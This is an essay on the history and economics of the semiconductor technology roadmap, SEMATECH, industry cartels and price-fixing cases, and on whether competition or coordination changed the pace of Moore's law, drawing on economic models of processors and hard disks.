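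Later editions used colours to mark how close each requirement was to a solution. White meant that manufacturers had one, yellow that engineers knew of one but could not yet use it in production, and red that nobody knew of one that would work in a factory. Engineers called the red entries "red bricks". In a set of slides, Kahng (2002) suggested also defining a red brick as anything that needed billions of dollars of research. In an early-2000s edition of the ITRS, the international roadmap, most of the red areas fell within the next five years, so the industry was planning around near-term requirements that it did not yet know how to meet.

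The colours showed researchers and funders which problems could delay a whole generation of chips. The US government used the roadmap to help set priorities for its spending on chip research. SEMATECH adopted it as its strategic plan and organised its programmes around the same list of technologies. The 1992 planners also found that the industry had put too much effort into factory technology compared with design, testing and packaging. SEMATECH's board started new programmes in those three neglected areas the next year. The roadmapping cost about $1 million a year, in an industry that was spending tens of billions on research by 1997.

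### Why suppliers needed a common date

A new node needs new lithography machines, coatings that react to their light, tools that can etch the finer pattern and instruments that can measure the result. A chip maker cannot begin production until the last of these is ready. If the different technologies are ready at dates *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, then

**start of production = the latest of *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ**

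A node is delayed if any technology it needs is late, even if the others are early. Suppose a node depends on eleven technologies, one for each of the 1992 working groups, and each has a 90 percent chance of being ready on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all eleven are on time is 0.9¹¹, or 31 percent. Raising each chance to 95 percent would raise the total to 57 percent. Moving money and engineers to the technology that is furthest behind would therefore help, but no single supplier can see the progress of all eleven.

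Suppliers also had to decide when to invest. A company that finishes a machine two years before the other technologies are ready has spent the money but cannot sell the machine. If it expects other suppliers to be late, it does better to wait, and its delay helps make the node late. If it expects them to be on time, it has good reason to be on time too. This is the assurance game described earlier, with suppliers as the players. If most suppliers believe a published date, it can change what they do even if nobody enforces it.

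Lithography needed the longest lead time. At the workshops of 1987 and 1988, planners realised that they had to choose a method quickly to reach 350 nanometres by 1993, because new machines took so long to develop. They considered X-rays, but did not foresee that an existing optical method could be extended that far. The industry settled on the optical method only in 1994. A shared date could still be useful when planners were wrong about the method, because the supporters of each method knew when they had to be ready.

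The move from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300-millimetre ones showed that a shared timetable can cost suppliers a great deal if their customers do not keep to it. The larger wafers needed new versions of most machines. Moore told the symposium that the industry had to move in "lock step", because equipment makers could not afford to develop separate new generations for both sizes. SEMATECH helped coordinate the change, but some suppliers complained that it had started too early. They had invested in 300-millimetre machines before chip makers were ready to buy them.

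### An "innovation cartel"

American firms did not lead in every technology on the list, and they and their suppliers worked across borders. SEMATECH began working with foreign chip makers on 300-millimetre wafers in 1995, and its US government funding ended the following year. In 1998 the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly revised the 1997 American roadmap, and in 1999 they published the first full international edition. The same five regions were still sponsoring the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2009) a decade later. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, wrote that no other global high-technology industry had all its major producers coordinating the direction and pace of new manufacturing technology in such detail.

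Lécuyer, the historian who studied Moore's use of the law at Intel, calls this arrangement an "innovation cartel" and says Intel led it. Intel still relied on outside suppliers. Moore had once had to persuade them with his forecast, but from 1992 he led the committee that wrote their timetable.

An ordinary cartel restricts output to keep prices high, and it usually needs a way to catch and punish members who sell too much. The roadmap had no quotas or penalties, and firms could ignore its targets or beat them. Its editions stated that they were for "technology assessment only" and took no account of commercial considerations for individual products. Firms met to discuss the targets under a 1984 US law that partly exempted registered research consortia from antitrust law.

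In economic theory, firms that plan research together may do more of it or less. Flamm and Wang review models in which a share β of each firm's results, between 0 and 1, leaks to its rivals. A firm that decides alone ignores two effects of its research on rivals. The leaked results lower their costs, but the firm's own lower costs take business from them. A group that sets its members' research budgets to maximise their joint profit counts both effects. It does more research than its members would separately when β is large, because the benefit to rivals outweighs the lost business, and less when β is small.

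The benefits of research on machines and materials spread widely among chip makers, because a supplier that improves a tool for one will usually sell it to others. SEMATECH concentrated its joint effort on suppliers, and so on the kind of research that these models predict cooperation will increase. Its members kept competing through their own research, which they tried to keep from each other.

Research spending figures do not clearly show what effect SEMATECH had. A study by the economists Irwin and Klenow found that its members spent slightly less on research, relative to sales, than they would have without it. Flamm and Wang found errors in that study and repeated it with more companies and data up to 1998. Their results also suggest that members spent somewhat less, by about 2 percent of sales in one version. But the estimates had wide margins of error and changed with the choice of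 firms and years.

Firms that cooperate can spend less on research and learn just as much, so lower spending would not show that cooperation slowed progress. If ten firms each need the same $10 million study, they spend $100 million doing it separately but only $10 million doing it once and sharing the results. Cooperation can also make new research worthwhile. Suppose two firms each need $60 million of preliminary work before they can start a $60 million project of their own that would earn $100 million. Alone, each would spend $120 million and lose $20 million, so neither would begin. If they share the preliminary work, each spends $90 million and makes a profit of $10 million. Together they spend $180 million on research instead of nothing.

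According to Flamm, Intel and other firms left the international roadmap around 2012. The remaining participants published the ITRS of 2013 and a reorganised edition called ITRS 2.0, which included *More Moore* (2015), a volume on further shrinking. The roadmap ended in 2016. The engineers' association IEEE runs its successor, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, whose editions include those from 2020 and 2023. The two-year cycle ended in 2014, while the old roadmap was still running, so a shared timetable was not enough to keep up the pace.

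### Did the roadmap shorten the cycle?

In 1992 SEMATECH adopted a long-range plan to cut the time between nodes from three years to two, mainly by working with suppliers. The table compares the dates in MicroTech 2000 and the first two national roadmaps with what happened. The last column uses Flamm's dates, the first of which is inferred from his remark that Intel, which reached 350 nanometres in 1995, was a year behind the DRAM makers.

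| Node | MicroTech 2000 | Roadmaps of 1992 and 1994 | First production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1993 | 1995 | 1994 |
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 120 or 130 nm | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

By 2001 chip makers were three years ahead of their own 1992 roadmap and only about a year behind MicroTech 2000, the plan whose cost they had questioned a decade earlier. MicroTech 2000 aimed only for engineering samples by 2000, not full production, but at 120 nanometres, a slightly finer process than chip makers had reached in 2001. Technical limits therefore did not require the roadmap's slower schedule.

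The shorter cycle made a large difference over time. Intel reached 14 nanometres in 2014, eight nodes after the 250-nanometre node of 1997. If each of those eight nodes had taken three years, Intel would have reached 14 nanometres in 2021.

The case that the roadmap sped things up rests mainly on the order of events. SEMATECH set its two-year aim in 1992, the 250-nanometre node arrived a year earlier than planned, and the next national roadmap, in 1997, put the following node two years later instead of three. Many people in the industry also believed that closer coordination between chip makers and suppliers had sped up innovation, and Flamm says this is why they kept supporting the roadmap.

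But the early arrival of 250 nanometres is weaker evidence than it seems. The DRAM makers had also reached 350 nanometres a year early, so the gap between the two nodes was still three years. On these dates, the first two-year step was from 250 nanometres in 1997 to 180 in 1999. Earlier industry roadmaps dated the change to two-year steps to 1995, and those after 2004 moved it to 1998. Flamm prefers a date in the mid-1990s, and dates in whole years are too rough to settle the matter. If the later date is right, the 1997 roadmap probably recorded a change already under way, since the 180-nanometre process must have been in development well before 1997. SEMATECH's work with suppliers from 1992 could still have contributed to the change.

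Intel's effort to catch up with DRAM makers may also explain the faster pace. Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985 and fell behind without the product that had driven its manufacturing technology. It reached the 1,000-nanometre node in 1989, two years after the DRAM makers, and the 800-nanometre node in 1991, three years after them. To catch up, Flamm writes, Intel began to adopt a new node every two years while the rest of the industry kept to three. It caught up in 1997 at 250 nanometres and then continued at roughly the same speed. Intel's two-year cycle therefore began before either the first roadmap or SEMATECH's new plan.

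However, Intel had an easier task while it was behind, because it could use types of machines that suppliers had already developed for the DRAM makers. After 1997 it could keep to a two-year cycle only if suppliers produced new machines that quickly, which SEMATECH had been trying to achieve. The demand for a faster cycle may have come from Intel, while SEMATECH and the roadmap helped suppliers meet it. The two explanations are also hard to separate because Intel belonged to SEMATECH and Intel's chairman led the roadmap committee.

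Competition from Asia was growing at the same time, as Korean firms had become major producers and Taiwanese firms were rising quickly. Flamm thinks introducing new technology faster was a logical response to this pressure, with or without a roadmap. This competition would also explain why firms outside SEMATECH sped up.

He doubts that anyone can separate these causes. Even the roadmap's own effect could have come about in two ways. Engineers may have solved problems sooner because they had divided up the work and found the gaps. Or a large group of chip makers may have shortened the cycle just by announcing that it was about to shorten, because suppliers believed them and invested sooner, a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind MacKenzie described. Both would produce the same dates. At the symposium where Moore spoke, the economist David Mowery similarly said that it is almost impossible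 to know what would have happened to the American industry without SEMATECH. Japan's long economic slump and American firms' move into new products also helped the American industry recover.

The change was also smaller in Intel's products than in the timetable. Flamm (2007), in *The Microeconomics of Microprocessor Innovation*, measured how many transistors Intel fitted into a given area of its desktop processors between 1993 and 2004. In memory chips, each node had historically raised this density 2.9-fold, through smaller features and cleverer design together. At that rate, a three-year cycle gives growth of 43 percent a year and a two-year cycle 70 percent. Intel's density grew by 53 percent a year, which matches a cycle of two and a half years:

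**2.9^(1 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 1.53**

It also matches a two-year cycle in which cleverness added less at each node than it had in memory chips. In either case, if processing cost per area stays constant, the cost of a transistor falls by about 35 percent a year. That is between the old rate of 30 percent and the 41 percent Flamm had calculated for a full two-year cycle.

This evidence suggests that rivalry made firms want to go faster and that coordination made it easier for their suppliers to keep up. Lécuyer adds that the roadmap itself could have increased the rivalry, because firms tried to beat its published targets. If every chip maker plans to reach 250 nanometres in 1998, a firm that gets there in 1997 has the node to itself for a year. Its rivals see this too, so they also aim for 1997. The planners then have to bring the later dates forward, as they did in 1997 when they moved the 180-nanometre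 node from 2001 to 1999.

A published date could work this way without enforcement because each firm gained by meeting it or arriving early. A later date gives firms the same reason to arrive early and more time to do it. The 1999 roadmap called for a return to a longer cycle, but chip makers introduced the next node after two years anyway.

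## Has the chip industry ever agreed to go slower?

Flamm ended his 2004 history of chip prices with a warning: "What the roadmap gives, the roadmap can also take away." Competitors worldwide were setting joint research targets, and he thought governments might one day have to reconsider where cooperation ended and collusion began. He was concerned because recent editions of the roadmap had scheduled a return to the three-year node cycle and slower growth in the number of bits on a DRAM chip.

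Chip makers and governments have also agreed to limit output or keep prices up. While those agreements were in force, they restrained capacity, but new nodes arrived at least as fast as before.

### Slower targets in the roadmap

In 1994 the chip industry's planners doubted that it could keep up its pace, but they could not agree on a rule for slowing down. In 1999 they did adopt a slower schedule. While preparing that year's edition of their roadmap, they noticed that new nodes had begun to arrive every two years, and they expected the 130-nanometre node in 2001. By the time they finished in November, they had returned to a three-year interval and moved the 130-nanometre node to 2002.

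The 2000 update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, reversed this within a year. It moved the 130-nanometre node up to 2001 and set out three schedules for the years after that. The first kept the next node, 100 nanometres, in 2005. The second moved it up to 2004, and the third, the most aggressive, replaced it with a 90-nanometre node in 2004. The update adopted the third. But all three schedules assumed that the industry would return to a three-year cycle after 2001, and so did the 2001 edition, according to Kahng's slides.

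The table compares these schedules with the dates that DRAM makers later reported.

| DRAM node | 1999 edition | 2000 update | Reported start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 1999 | 2000 |
| 130 nm | 2002 | 2001 | 2002 |
| 100 or 90 nm | 2005 (100 nm) | 2004 (90 nm) | 2004 (90 nm) |

Flamm wrote that the industry ignored the 1999 target, because 130 nanometres arrived in 2001, two years after 180. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (ITRS, 2003) explains that the planners had started to count a chip as being in production only once customers had approved it. By this stricter test, 130 nanometres arrived in 2002, the year the 1999 edition had named. But the 180-nanometre node also arrived a year later by this test, so the step between them still took two years, and Flamm's conclusion holds on either set of dates. DRAM makers then took two more years to reach 90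 nanometres, although the planners had again expected three.

The planners kept the three-year forecast for the years after 2004. This time it was roughly right for DRAM but wrong for other chips. The next table shows how their expectations changed between ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) and ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2009). The figures are half-pitches (half the distance from one line on a chip to the next) in nanometres.

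| Product | 2010, as expected in 2005 | 2010, as expected in 2009 | 2013, as expected in 2005 | 2013, as expected in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 45 | 45 | 32 | 32 |
| Logic chips | 45 | 45 | 32 | 27 |
| Flash memory | 40 | 32 | 28 | 23 |

The planners did not change the figures for DRAM. A survey of manufacturers had led them to put DRAM on a cycle of two and a half years up to 2010, with three years per node after that. Flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, was supposed to slow to three years per node in the middle of the decade, but the planners extended its two-year cycle to 2010. They also put logic chips on a two-year cycle until 2013, and Intel kept to two years until 2014.

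In 2005 the planners expected flash to reach 32 nanometres one year before DRAM, and by 2009 they expected the gap to be three years. DRAM had led the industry to each new node for decades, but when it slowed, makers of other chips went ahead and gave suppliers a reason to keep developing finer tools. The same would probably have happened if DRAM makers alone had agreed to slow down.

### More slowly growing memory chips

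Flamm's other worry was a slowdown in the growth of the number of bits on a DRAM chip. This number had doubled every 18 months, and the roadmaps he had read called for a doubling every two years. The 2003 planners lengthened the doubling time to an average of two and a half years, and Allan (2010), in slides summarising the 2009 edition, gives three years. So the industry met the slower target, and planners replaced it with even slower ones.

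The reasons were mostly technical and commercial. The number of bits that fit on a chip is

**bits per chip = (chip area × share of the chip used for memory cells) ÷ (*a* × *f*²)**

where *f* is the half-pitch and *a* is a number that describes how compactly engineers have designed the cell. In 2003 the planners assumed a chip of 139 square millimetres, 63 percent of it memory cells, with *f* at about 100 nanometres and *a* at 8. That gives a little over a billion bits. They had expected *a* to fall to 6 by 2003, which would have fitted a third more bits into the same space, but engineers had not found a way to do it. The planners now put this improvement off until 2008.

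They also wanted to keep chips in volume production below 140 square millimetres. Until then, each generation of DRAM chips had been larger than the last, which accounted for some of the extra bits. If chips stay the same size, the number of bits can grow only as fast as the cells shrink.

A chip with half the bits on half the silicon costs roughly half as much to make, so its cost per bit is about the same. The decision to stop enlarging chips therefore did not slow the fall in memory costs. That fall slowed because the design of a more compact cell was delayed, and until engineers solved the problem, each bit took up a third more silicon than planned.

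### Forecasts or attempts at restraint?

The 1999 schedule is the most suspicious of these targets because the planners had seen the two-year trend and expected it to continue to 2001, but still scheduled a slower step after that. Flamm thought there might be something wistful or nostalgic about the repeated return to a three-year cycle. Chip makers and suppliers would both have had reason to want a longer cycle, since it would have given them more time to earn back the cost of each generation of machines.

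But when the planners saw in 2000 that firms would beat the 1999 schedule, they changed the schedule rather than try to hold firms to it. Each time the slowdown they had forecast failed to arrive, they forecast it for a later date. In 2000 they expected three-year steps after 2001, in 2003 after 2004, and in 2009 after 2010 for memory and after 2013 for logic. The 2005 ITRS describes its headline targets as based partly on the "compelling economic strategy" of keeping up the historical rate of progress.

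The targets were not binding, and the planners ruled out using them as the basis for a legal claim. Many of the later dates were for requirements marked in red as unsolved, and the editors warned readers not to treat those numbers as targets.

Firms did treat the other numbers as targets, but they tried to beat them. The planners noted in 2003 and again in 2005 that companies often used the main figures as goals to reach "ahead of schedule to secure industry leadership", which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. Their definition of a new node also reflected how closely firms followed each other. They counted a node as in production only if a second company began production within three months of the first, though by 2009 they acknowledged that the second company sometimes took longer.

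The roadmap did give firms information about each other, which is one thing an agreement to slow down would need. In 2005, 1,288 experts helped revise it, about half of them from chip makers, and the planners surveyed manufacturers about when they had started producing each node. But such a survey reveals that a firm has moved early only after its chips are ready to sell, and late discovery makes cheating profitable in the repeated game described earlier.

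The evidence therefore suggests that the slower targets were forecasts, perhaps with some hope mixed in. They are a weak test of whether firms could slow down by agreement, because nobody promised to follow them.

### The agreement of 1986

In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed a five-year agreement on semiconductors. Memory chip prices had collapsed the year before, and most American firms had stopped making DRAM. American firms accused Japanese firms of dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices, often below cost. The US government suspended its cases against the Japanese firms, and in return the Japanese government promised to prevent dumping in the United States and other countries.

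The US and Japanese governments both policed the restraint. The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese firm from that firm's own costs. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry monitored export prices and, early in 1987, pressed memory makers to cut production. American officials decided that this was not enough, and in April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese electronics.

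In 1988 memory chips became scarce and their prices rose, though prices had usually fallen by around 30 percent a year. Demand for computers was also recovering, so the production cuts explain only part of the rise. Korean firms, which the Japanese ministry could not guide, took advantage of the high prices to expand. By the early 1990s Samsung had become the world's largest DRAM maker.

The legal basis of the restraint also weakened. After a complaint from the European Community, a trade panel ruled in 1988 that Japan's controls on chip exports to other countries broke international trade rules. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991, they dropped the minimum prices.

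Flamm's figures show that quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell by 40 percent a year from 1975 to 1985 but by only 20 percent a year from 1985 to 1994. After nine years of 20 percent declines, a $100 chip would cost about $13, compared with about $4 at the long-run average of 30 percent.

The agreement cannot account for all of this difference. The earlier rate was unusually high, partly because Japanese firms were lowering manufacturing costs as they entered the market. Prices of microprocessors, which the minimum-price system did not cover, also fell more slowly after 1985, by 27 percent a year instead of 37. But the slowdown was much larger in DRAM, and Flamm lists government policy and trade disputes among the reasons the period was exceptional.

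New nodes did not slow down with prices. From Flamm's comparison of Intel with its competitors, DRAM makers reached the 1,000-nanometre node in 1987 and 350 nanometres in 1994. With the usual shrink per node, the number of nodes between these two is

**ln(1,000 ÷ 350) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 2.9**

That is one node about every 2.4 years, or every 2.7 years if 350 nanometres arrived in 1995, the date in the later roadmaps. In both cases, DRAM makers were introducing nodes slightly more often than the usual one every three years. The dates are only in whole years, but even allowing for that imprecision, a delay is unlikely.

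### The price-fixing cartel of 1998 to 2002

The next case was a secret agreement between memory makers, which exchanged information about prices and coordinated what they charged large computer manufacturers. Between 2004 and 2006, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $729 million in fines between them. Several of their executives went to prison. In 2010 the European Commission also fined memory makers a total of €331 million for a cartel that it said ran from July 1998 to June 2002.

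The firms had no court or ministry to enforce their agreement, so each depended on information about the others' prices. When sales of personal computers slumped in 2001, memory prices collapsed even though the cartel was still operating. It ended in June 2002, when American investigators began demanding documents. Micron, which had taken part, cooperated with them and escaped prosecution.

The firms in the DRAM cartel colluded on price but still competed to reach new nodes. The cartel's dates almost match the fastest run of new nodes in DRAM's history. Manufacturers told the roadmap's planners that 250 nanometres went into production in 1998, 180 in 2000 and 130 in 2002.

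A cartel that keeps prices up can make the next node more attractive to its members, because they keep more of the saving from lower costs. Suppose a cartel holds the price of a chip at $5 and each member spends $4 to make one. A member that moves to the next node and cuts its cost to $2.50 raises its profit on each chip from $1 to $2.50. In a competitive market, rivals would soon make the same move and the price would fall with the cost.

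A limit on output can have a similar effect if it caps the number of wafers each firm may process, because a firm can still sell more bits by moving to a node that fits twice as many on each wafer. To slow the pace itself, firms would have to agree on research, purchases of new machines or the date they start using them. Neither the 1986 agreement nor the cartel did this.

### Memory supply in 2025 and 2026

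Samsung, SK Hynix (formerly Hynix) and Micron now control roughly 90 percent of the world's DRAM supply, according to *"DRAM oligopolists" are working together to inflate prices and choke supply* (Hunt, 2026). In June 2026 the three firms were sued in a class action in a US federal court. The 17 plaintiffs, who include small businesses and individual consumers, accuse the firms of restricting supply to push up prices, according to *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Samsung* (Matei, 2026).

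The case centers on high-bandwidth memory, a type of DRAM made by stacking several chips on top of each other and used mostly beside AI processors. All three firms have moved production towards it. The plaintiffs allege that the firms used this shift as an excuse to keep the output of ordinary DRAM low (Saleem, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, And Micron Now Face A US Federal Class-Action Lawsuit*).

The same facts have an innocent explanation. If AI companies will pay more for high-bandwidth memory, each firm has its own reason to make more of it, whatever the other two do. *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* (James, 2026) reports that federal courts had already declined twice to infer an agreement from parallel production cuts by DRAM makers. But in November 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss this case, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of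 conspiring* (2026). The judge compared the chip makers to "hawks flying in formation" and found collusion plausible after prices had surged by 500 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Micron*.

A plausible claim is only enough for the case to continue, so nobody has yet shown that the firms agreed on anything. The alleged agreement concerned how much ordinary DRAM to make, not when to introduce the next node. If the firms made no agreement, the case would still show that three firms can hold back supply at the same time without a promise or a penalty, because each expects to earn more that way. Delaying a node this way is harder, because a firm that holds back while another goes ahead loses sales to a cheaper and better product.

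### The 450-millimetre wafer

The 450-millimetre wafer is the clearest case of an advance that the whole industry planned and then gave up. It was to be the next size after 300 millimetres.

The 2005 roadmap named 2012 as the year volume production on these wafers would begin. The planners took the date from an economic model and meant it mainly to get the working groups started on the technical problems. Allan's slides show that by the 2009 edition the planners expected only pilot lines in 2012, and production between 2014 and 2016. They were still planning for the change in ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2013), which urged the industry to develop technology that would serve both sizes. Production never began, and by 2020 Flamm considered it highly uncertain that the larger wafers would ever be used.

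A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. If a new machine processes the larger wafers as quickly as an old one processes the smaller, 44 new machines can replace 100 old ones. If each old machine costs $10 million, the supplier earns $1 billion from 100 of them and has to charge almost $23 million each to earn the same from 44. At that price the chip maker saves nothing on machines, but at any lower price the supplier loses revenue, and it also has to recover what it spent developing the new model.

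The two sides could still share savings on labour and factory space, but only if they agreed how to divide them and who would pay for development. Suppliers had reason to be wary because some had invested too early in 300-millimetre machines. They also had to keep developing tools for each new node. The 2009 planners noted that suppliers had to deliver early versions of these tools two to three years before production while still supporting older factories, and that preparing for 450-millimetre wafers further strained their research budgets.

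In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to help fund research at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, including work on machines for 450-millimetre wafers. ASML paused the 450-millimetre work at the end of 2013 because it was no longer clear when its customers would want the machines. So besides funding, a supplier needed to know that enough customers would switch to the larger wafers, and when.

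The benefit was probably smaller than the wafer's area suggests. A lithography machine exposes one small part of the wafer at a time, so it takes about 2.25 times as long over the larger one. Suppose lithography makes up 35 percent of processing cost, as in the first roadmap's budget, and saves nothing. If the other steps cost 40 percent more per wafer, their cost per area falls to 1.4 ÷ 2.25, or 62 percent of what it was. The total is then

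**0.35 + 0.65 × 0.62 ≈ 0.75**

On these assumptions, larger wafers would have made each transistor about 25 percent cheaper. Intel's cost per transistor was falling by about 17 percent a year at the time, so the saving equalled about a year and a half of ordinary progress. Intel had expected to switch to larger wafers at the 22-nanometre node, but it reached that node on schedule in 2012 using 300-millimetre wafers.

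## Would the pace be slower with less competition?

If fear of rivals kept chip makers on schedule, a firm without rivals should have been free to slow down. Economists disagree about whether it would. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from a better product, because it replaces sales the monopolist already has. Joseph Schumpeter had argued twenty years earlier that competition can discourage research, since rivals push down the price of a new product before its inventor has earned back the cost. In *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) called the results of 70 years of research "decidedly mixed". They thought the answer probably differed between industries, so they studied only personal computer processors.

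### Intel without AMD

Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95 percent of these processors. Goettler and Gordon collected quarterly figures for 1993 to 2004 on prices, sales, speed and research spending, along with surveys of which processors American households owned. They then built a model in which firms and buyers both plan ahead. Every quarter, each firm sets a price and a research budget. Its research either fails or makes its processor 20 percent faster, and

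**chance of success = *a* × *x* ÷ (1 + *a* × *x*)**

where *x* is research spending in millions of dollars and *a* measures how efficiently the firm does research. Their estimate of *a* for Intel was 0.001. Spending $1 billion in a quarter therefore gives Intel a 50 percent chance of success, and spending $2 billion raises the chance only to 67 percent. A firm that has fallen behind finds progress easier, because it can learn from the leader.

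Processors hardly wear out, so a buyer compares a new one with the one they already own. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases replaced an older machine. By the model's estimates, someone who planned to keep a processor for four years would pay $51 for a 20 percent gain in speed, but would value the trouble of upgrading at $48. A single gain of that size is barely worth buying, so most people wait until several have accumulated. In the simulations, the average upgrade was to a processor 3.6 times as fast.

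Goettler and Gordon then simulated the same market as if AMD had never existed. They also simulated a market with two firms as strong as Intel, and one run by a planner who maximises the combined benefit to firms and buyers. The doubling times in the table are derived from the rates of innovation in their simulations.

| Market | Chance of a 20% improvement per quarter | Time for speed to double |
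|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | 19.0 months |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | 18.3 months |
| Two firms like Intel | 0.501 | 22.8 months |
| Planner | 0.869 | 13.1 months |

Innovation would be 4.2 percent higher without AMD. Intel would then compete only with the processors it had already sold. Once most people had one, Intel would sell few more unless new processors were fast enough to make them upgrade. With nobody to undercut it, Intel could also charge for much of the value of that extra speed, which would make research more profitable. Competition from AMD lowers prices, so buyers keep more of the gain. Two firms as strong as Intel would compete so hard on price that research would be even less profitable, and progress would slow.

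AMD changes the time each doubling takes by only about three weeks. Without AMD, Intel would spend $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice the two firms' combined $830 million, but most of the extra money would achieve little because of diminishing returns.

Buyers are still better off with AMD because prices are lower. Their consumer surplus, the value they get from processors beyond what they pay, is also 4.2 percent higher, or about $12 billion a year. Without AMD, the newest chips would improve slightly faster, but people would use older computers because they would keep their processors until they could buy one about five times as fast.

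### When the result reverses

The result depends on replacement purchases. If many people are buying their first computer, a monopolist can sell them its existing processor and has less need to improve it. But competing firms have more new customers to fight over, so they improve faster. Goettler and Gordon assumed that new buyers equal to 2.6 percent of the market arrived each quarter, which matched the growth of computer ownership in American homes. They found that if the market grew fast enough, two firms would innovate more than one. The market for processors in new data centres is closer to that case, because customers are mostly adding processors instead of replacing them.

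How easily firms learn from each other also matters. In the simulations with two equal firms, a laggard that can copy almost everything catches up quickly, which gives the leader little reason to build a lead, while a laggard that can copy nothing eventually gives up. In between, when a laggard gets 30 to 40 percent as much help as in the main estimate, two firms innovate up to 4 percent more than a monopolist. Two firms also innovate more than a monopolist if firms set prices without considering how today's sales reduce tomorrow's, or if buyers care much more about speed and less about price. Actual buyers' estimated preferences were far from that last case.

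AMD was present throughout the period, so there are no direct data on what Intel would have done without it. The estimated effect of 4 percent comes from a model, and it is small enough that changes to the model can reverse it. Under the main assumptions, a large slowdown without AMD looks unlikely, but it is unclear whether competition made Intel slightly faster or slightly slower.

The model is also hard to apply to Moore's law because it measures processor speed, which depends on design as well as manufacturing. It assumes that outside suppliers keep improving their equipment at a steady rate, so it would not account for any drop in their investment caused by losing AMD as a customer.

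### Faster launches or better equipment?

Intel began replacing its processors more quickly in the second half of the 1990s. In a 2004 paper, the economist Ana Aizcorbe found that this could have been a profit-maximising response to competition from AMD. A firm with a new processor can first sell it at a high price to the keenest buyers and then lower the price for everyone else. If a rival brings out a similar processor, the firm has to cut its price sooner, and it needs another new product before it can charge a high price again.

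This points in the opposite direction from Goettler and Gordon's result, but the two can be reconciled, because a firm can launch more products without making faster progress. For example, it could release a 40 percent improvement as one processor after a year, or as two processors six months apart, each 18 percent faster than the last.

Intel's processors began to fall in price faster in the mid-1990s. *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry* (Aizcorbe and Kortum, 2004) reports that processors introduced before 1995 stayed on the market for nearly three years, and later ones for less than two. Most started at $600 to $750 and left the market at $100 to $150. A fall from $675 to $125, the midpoints of those ranges, is 43 percent a year over three years and 57 percent a year over two.

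But this pattern could arise without competition from AMD. Aizcorbe and Kortum modelled an industry in which each new generation of factory equipment makes better chips and the equipment improves at a fixed rate. A factory keeps making an old chip until its price falls to the cost of producing one more. If that rate is higher, newer chips push down the price of older ones sooner, so each chip spends less time on the market. This happens whether the industry has many competing firms or one, so the price record alone cannot show that AMD made Intel hurry.

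*A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2013) examines when chipmakers buy new equipment. Between 1971 and 2008, Intel adopted fourteen generations of equipment, and the length of a transistor shrank by a factor of 222. In the model, a firm waits until the best equipment on sale is far enough ahead of its own, then buys it. Suppose it buys when new equipment can make transistors 0.7 times as long as those its current equipment makes. The firm then buys about every three years if suppliers reduce transistor length by 11 percent a year, and every two years if they reduce it by 16 percent.

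Pillai measured progress by processor speed rather than price, because competition and demand can change prices even when the technology stays the same. Speed grew by about 28 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50 percent a year from 1990 to 2000 and 23 percent a year from 2001 to 2008. In Pillai's model, the acceleration came from suppliers developing better equipment more quickly, and the slowdown came from chip design. Equipment kept improving after 2000, but overheating forced designers to put several processor cores on each chip instead of making one core faster, which used the extra transistors less effectively.

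The long-run rate of progress in this model depends only on how fast equipment improves and how well designers use the additional transistors. A chip maker that waits longer to upgrade falls further behind the best equipment, but its average rate of progress stays the same. If it skips every second generation, it shrinks its transistors to 0.49 times their length every four years instead of 0.7 times every two. Its delay would slow the long-run pace only if it also slowed its suppliers, perhaps by depriving them of the sales that pay for their research.

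Pillai's model cannot show whether less competition would slow the pace, because it takes the suppliers' rate of improvement as given. Pillai can say that better equipment arrived faster in the 1990s, but not whether the cause was competition between chip makers, competition between suppliers or the industry's coordination.

### Hard disks, from a dozen makers to three

Hard disks, which store data on spinning magnetic platters, offer evidence from an actual fall in the number of competitors, which the processor studies lack. About a dozen firms made them in the mid-1990s, and only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba were left by 2012. Hard disks also had their own version of Moore's law, named after Mark Kryder, Seagate's chief technology officer, whom Scientific American interviewed in 2005 for *Kryder's Law*.

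Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, modelled how the industry shrank. In each period, one firm, chosen at random, can leave the industry, pay to improve its productivity, offer to buy a rival or do nothing. They inferred each firm's costs from its market share, assuming that firms with lower costs sell more, and then estimated what research and mergers must have cost for the firms' choices to make sense.

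A firm's incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of firms went from one to three, because a firm with rivals wants to improve before they do. Beyond three, more competitors made less difference, and they often reduced innovation for weak firms and in later years. In a 2019 presentation of the study, Igami and Uetake compared rules that would stop mergers at different points.

| Rule | Average number of firms | Total innovations |
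|---|---|---|
| Allow mergers down to one firm | 5.80 | 45.45 |
| Allow mergers down to two | 6.12 | 47.84 |
| Allow mergers down to three (actual practice) | 6.24 | 48.79 |
| Allow mergers down to six | 6.46 | 50.48 |

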